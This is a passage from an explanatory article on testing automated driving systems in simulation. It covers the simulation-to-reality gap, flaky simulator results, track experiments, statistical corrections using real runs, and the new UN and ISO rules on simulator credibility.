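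A simulation of the car's software alone could not have produced that failure, because the wrong answer came from a human remote assistant. To include it, a tester would have to simulate the assistant too, and would need to know how often assistants make such mistakes and how long they take to reply. Recordings of street traffic don't contain that information, so it would have to come from the company's logs.

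## Whether simulated results hold on real roads

A test set with the right scenarios in the right proportions still gives wrong results if the car behaves differently in the simulator than it would in the same situation on a road. This difference is called the simulation-to-reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* distinguishes two ways in which it can mislead testers. If the simulated world is easier than the real one, the car passes tests that it would fail on the road, which gives false confidence. If the simulator introduces difficulties that don't exist on the road, it produces false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults that the car doesn't have.

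### Where the gap comes from

Vehicle physics is one source of differences between simulated and real results. In the made-up crosswalk search, the car braked from 11 metres per second to a stop in 11 metres, slowing by 5.5 metres per second squared. If the real car manages only 4.5 on a damp road, it needs 13.4 metres to stop. Every simulated run in which the car stopped with less than 2.4 metres to spare would then be a collision in reality. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) found that the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

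Simulated sensor data differ from real data in ways that are hard to list in full. UniAD detected objects less well in Li and colleagues' rendered streets than in real photographs, even along the recorded path. Fremont and colleagues mention that simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real sensor. Testers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, say that materials, reflections and weather also differ. They consider perception especially hard to test because its errors affect the rest of the system. If the car detects a pedestrian late, for example, the planner has less time to respond.

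Timing differs because the software often runs on one computer in the laboratory and another in the car. A car travelling at 11 metres per second goes 1.1 metres further before it starts to brake if the delay is a tenth of a second longer.

The remaining source of error is how other road users are simulated. Replayed cars can't react to the ego vehicle, which causes false alarms such as the rear-end collisions in Li and colleagues' tests. A simulated driver who always brakes in time hides unsafe driving, because the ego vehicle can cut in too closely without being hit. The same simulator can therefore overstate the risk in some scenarios and understate it in others.

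Most research tries to narrow the gap between simulation and real roads rather than measure its effect on test results. Of the 235 studies in the review, 76 per cent propose a way to reduce it. Only 61 studies measure more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. More realistic images don't show that a car will pass and fail the same tests in simulation as on a road.

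### Simulators that disagree

A simulator can also give different results for the same test. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard scenarios ten times each in CARLA, using the same end-to-end driving system every time. The results varied between runs in 96 of the scenarios (43.6 per cent). They counted two results as the same only if the car broke each safety rule the same number of times, so not all 96 switched between a pass and a fail. But collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most.

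In some runs of one scenario, a car in the next lane pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash that stopped the ego vehicle. In other runs, the car was still behind when it cut in, and the ego vehicle recovered from a milder collision and finished the route. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs began to differ within the first few simulation steps. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect several causes, including parallel tasks that finish in a different order, rounding errors, and software that follows the computer's clock instead of simulated time.

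In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results. The driving systems and scenarios also differed, so the two figures don't show which simulator is more consistent.

If a scenario ends in a crash in 30 per cent of runs, a tester who runs it once has a 70 per cent chance of recording a pass. With ten runs, the chance of missing the crash falls to about 3 per cent. Without repeats, engineers may believe that an update fixed a fault when the run after it was just luckier, and a search algorithm may follow random changes in the score.

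Moving a test to another simulator can also change the result. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of driver-assistance software in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes the agreement between those simulators as low. *SimFusion* (2026) describes a test method that uses both simple and more detailed simulators. The researchers reran scenarios in the detailed simulators when outcomes were inconsistent.

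*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) responds to such disagreements by combining several simulators. The right way to combine them depends on the purpose. Reporting only the failures that occur in every simulator saves engineers from false alarms, but it also misses real faults that only one simulator can reproduce. For a safety claim, it would be wiser to count a scenario as passed only if the car passes it in every simulator. Neither rule helps if all the simulators make the same mistake, such as leaving out glare.

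### The same crossing in simulation and on a track

Fremont and colleagues tested whether simulated results carry over to a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California, from lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs. The same software, Apollo 3.5, drove both the real car, a Lincoln, and the simulated one.

In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

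The team chose seven of these cases and repeated them on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform, for a total of 23 runs.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs based on simulated failures were also unsafe on the track, as was one of the 15 based on simulated passes. In one run, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car inched forward and hit it. In four of the six unsafe runs, the planner switched back and forth between giving way and going first. Simulation helped the team find real faults that a few randomly chosen track tests could easily have missed.

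The distances matched less well. In the case that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track, the closest distance was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres in the unsafe run. In another case, it was 4.78 metres in the simulator but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs.

Some of that spread came from the track equipment, because a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues used the dummy's measured motion from four track runs to simulate each run again five times. They compared the car's paths by their largest deviation in position or timing, in metres or seconds. By this measure, the real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, while repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1 to 4. The team concluded that the simulator alone was not accurate enough to support guarantees about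 the real car.

The dummy also followed a script in both settings. The experiment therefore tested the simulated car, sensors and software, but not whether a real pedestrian would hesitate in that way or step back as the car crept forward.

### A model car in two rooms

A more recent experiment found much poorer agreement, though with a small model car. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove the car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a digital copy. They tested an end-to-end system that steered from camera images and a modular one that detected obstacles with a depth sensor. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

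The table shows the number of failed runs. The last two columns describe tests that combined the real car with simulation.

| System and course | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual obstacles added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
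| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The real car never failed on the one course where the simulated car always failed, but it failed in 7 of 24 runs on the five courses where the simulated car always passed.

Perception explained most of the disagreement. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles on the hard course, the real car completed all eight runs, and its path closely matched the simulated one. The simulated depth sensor was too good to cause the detection errors that had made the real car fail. The end-to-end system, which had learned from real camera images of the first room, failed in the unfamiliar room, probably because the background looked different, and the simulator did not reproduce that difference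 well enough to affect the system.

All seven missed failures came from two of the six combinations, and the tests used a toy-sized car in a laboratory, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often simulated and real results would differ for a full-size car. It is better evidence of why they differ. A simulator can both miss real failures and predict false ones for the same car, and in these tests sensor data mattered more than physics.

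### Which error matters

For an engineer looking for faults, a false alarm mainly wastes time. Three out of eight simulated failures didn't recur in Fremont and colleagues' track tests, but a search with that result is still worthwhile because the other five failures were real. A failure that simulation misses is a lost chance to find a fault, but another scenario may expose the same fault.

A developer who wants to claim that the car is safe has to worry much more about simulated passes that would fail in reality. Let $P_{\text{sim}}$ be the failure rate in simulation, $r$ the share of simulated failures that recur and $m$ the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. The real failure rate is then

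$$P_{\text{real}} = r\,P_{\text{sim}} + m\,(1 - P_{\text{sim}})$$

The track results give $r$ = 5/8 and $m$ = 1/15. With these values, a simulated failure rate of 2 per cent would correspond to a real rate of about 8 per cent, and more than four-fifths of the real failures would come from scenarios the car had passed in simulation. The true value of $m$ is probably lower, because the team chose some passes that were close to failures. But with only 15 runs, $m$ could be as high as 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

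The value of $m$ matters more for safer systems. Suppose a car crashes once in a million simulated approaches and $m$ is 1 in 10,000, meaning that 1 in every 10,000 simulated passes would be a crash in reality. The real crash rate is then about 100 times the simulated one. Using the formula behind Kalra and Paddock's mileages, showing by track tests alone that $m$ is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take 1,200 half-days of driving.

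### Putting real parts into the test

Testers can narrow the gap by replacing some of the simulated parts with real ones. Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the car's own computer:

1. Engineers connect the computer to the simulator.
2. The simulator sends it sensor signals at the rate the real sensors would.
3. The computer runs the driving software and returns steering and braking commands.
4. The simulator moves the virtual car accordingly, and the cycle repeats in real time.

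Running the driving software on the car's own computer during a simulation can reveal delays and processor overload that would not appear on a powerful laboratory computer. The tyres, the street and the sensor data are still simulated.

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing, as in the Mcity tests, puts a real car among virtual traffic while the simulator tracks the car's position. This removes errors in the simulated vehicle physics. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' full simulation, the model car travelled 30 per cent too far in a simple acceleration test and turned left with a radius of 0.98 metres instead of 1.79. Using the real car almost eliminated both errors, but the end-to-end system still failed every run on the hard course because it was receiving simulated images.

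Mixed-reality testing keeps the real sensor data too, and adds only the things that would be dangerous or expensive to provide:

1. Cameras around the room measure the car's position 100 times a second and send it to the simulator.
2. The simulator renders only the virtual obstacle, as the car would see it from there.
3. Software pastes the obstacle into the real camera image. For the depth sensor, it compares the real and virtual distances at each point and keeps the shorter one.
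4. The driving system responds, the real car moves, and the cycle repeats.

Mixed reality reproduced the real car's failure count in all six combinations. This is a strong result for a small experiment, and it suggests that real sensor data are worth the extra effort. However, the obstacle is still computer-generated. Mixed reality can show whether the car avoids a pedestrian it has detected, but it is a poor test of whether the camera would detect a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge.

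### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A statistical correction lets the tester keep a flawed simulator and still get a sound estimate of some quantities. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a standard technique called control variates, which works like this:

1. Drive $n$ scenarios with the real car and record a measure of performance $F$, such as the closest distance to another vehicle.
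2. Recreate the same scenarios in the simulator and record its value $G$ for each.
3. Simulate $k$ further scenarios of the same kind and record their values $G'$.
4. Work out from the pairs how strongly $F$ rises and falls with $G$, which determines a weight $\beta$.
5. Combine everything in the estimate

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

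Suppose a car leaves an average gap of 6 metres in 100 real approaches to a crosswalk, and the simulator gives 7 metres for the same 100. Another 10,000 simulated approaches average 7.4 metres. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate for the real car is $6 - 7 + 7.4 = 6.4$ metres. The paired results show that the simulator overstates the gap by a metre on average, and the large simulated sample shows that the 100 real approaches were slightly harder than usual.

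A constant error in the simulator therefore does no harm. What matters is how well the simulated results predict the real ones from scenario to scenario, measured by the correlation $\rho$. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

With 100 pairs, 10,000 simulated runs and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate's variance is about a fifth of what the real runs alone would give, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 500 real runs alone. At a correlation of 0.5, it is only as precise as one from about 133, and simulating a million more scenarios would barely help.

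Luo and colleagues, who mostly work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tried this on real driving logs. To estimate the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, they used 138 pairs and 781 additional simulated runs. The correlation was 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real runs. With a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulations improved the estimate by less than 1 per cent. A learned correction that also used the robot's commanded speed improved it by about 6 per cent.

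The method suits averages of quantities that vary from run to run, but it helps much less with crash rates. If none of the 138 real runs ends in a crash, every $F$ is zero, so the pairs show no correlation and $\beta$ is zero. The estimated crash rate is then also zero, whatever the simulator produced. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet cover extreme outcomes. They also assume that all the scenarios come from the traffic the car will meet, so a tester can't simply feed in adversarial tests. They suggest importance sampling as a possible extension. The correction also can't work for events with no real recording to pair with, such as the tornado that Waymo's model generated.

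### What official rules ask

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and the companion Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must back their safety claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and their virtual testing tools must meet credibility criteria. The cars must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver.

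Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) described it as a draft and gave the countries party to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. The companion regulation serves countries with other certification systems. The United States said in January that it would publish the draft for public comment.

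Session reports published with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) explain that the rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, a safety case, and monitoring after release. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum.) The simulator's credibility is therefore part of the manufacturer's argument, which an assessor has to judge.

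UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposed amendment from June, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, meaning all the programs and models behind a simulated test. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a note on the draft wording, says that assessors may use virtual tests to check a manufacturer's claims if the tests are within the toolchain's capabilities. Tests in a simulator that gives the planner a perfect list of objects would then be acceptable evidence about braking decisions but not about detecting pedestrians. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers ways of assessing a simulator's credibility.

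A new standard, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, offers a common method for that assessment. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: its performance, the process of developing it, and how testers use it. All three are necessary because a simulator may reproduce braking accurately on a dry road and still give misleading results if an update changes the tyre model without new checks, or if a tester uses it for snow. The standard can support an application under Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Wayve, a British developer that contributed to the standard, hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

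The EU's 2022 rules already apply. Like the UN draft, they combine tests with the manufacturer's documentation and a safety management system, and they include criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains. Their scope is narrower, covering only fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or in a parking facility. They define an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, which is a less strict standard than the UN draft's competent driver.

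China issued its mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, in August, and 肖 reports that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. China's representative told the UN working group in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

A manufacturer can prepare for a fixed list of tests without making the car safer in other situations. A safety case can address the particular car and its operational design domain, but it will omit any simulator flaw the manufacturer hasn't noticed. Assessors can reduce the risk of missing such a flaw by choosing some of the simulated scenarios themselves and repeating them on a track. Monitoring after release provides another check, but by then the car is already on public roads.

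### What testers in industry report

Practitioners see the gap between simulation and real roads as a serious unsolved problem. *From Research to Practice* reports 12 challenges listed by people who test driving systems at one large car company, five of whom rated each challenge for importance and urgency. The challenge of establishing a simulator's credibility and managing the gap scored 4.2 out of 5, behind only two about testing end-to-end systems, which both scored 4.4. Five people at one company are too few to represent the industry, but their rating is consistent with what *In the Driver's Seat* reports from several companies.

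The testers in that study judge a simulator by its purpose, so they may accept one for planning and control but not for perception or hardware timing. They also report that the neural network in the car often differs from the one that passed the earlier tests, because engineers have to shrink it to run on the car's computer, for example by storing its numbers less precisely or removing some of its connections. The companies therefore run the simulations again with the smaller version.
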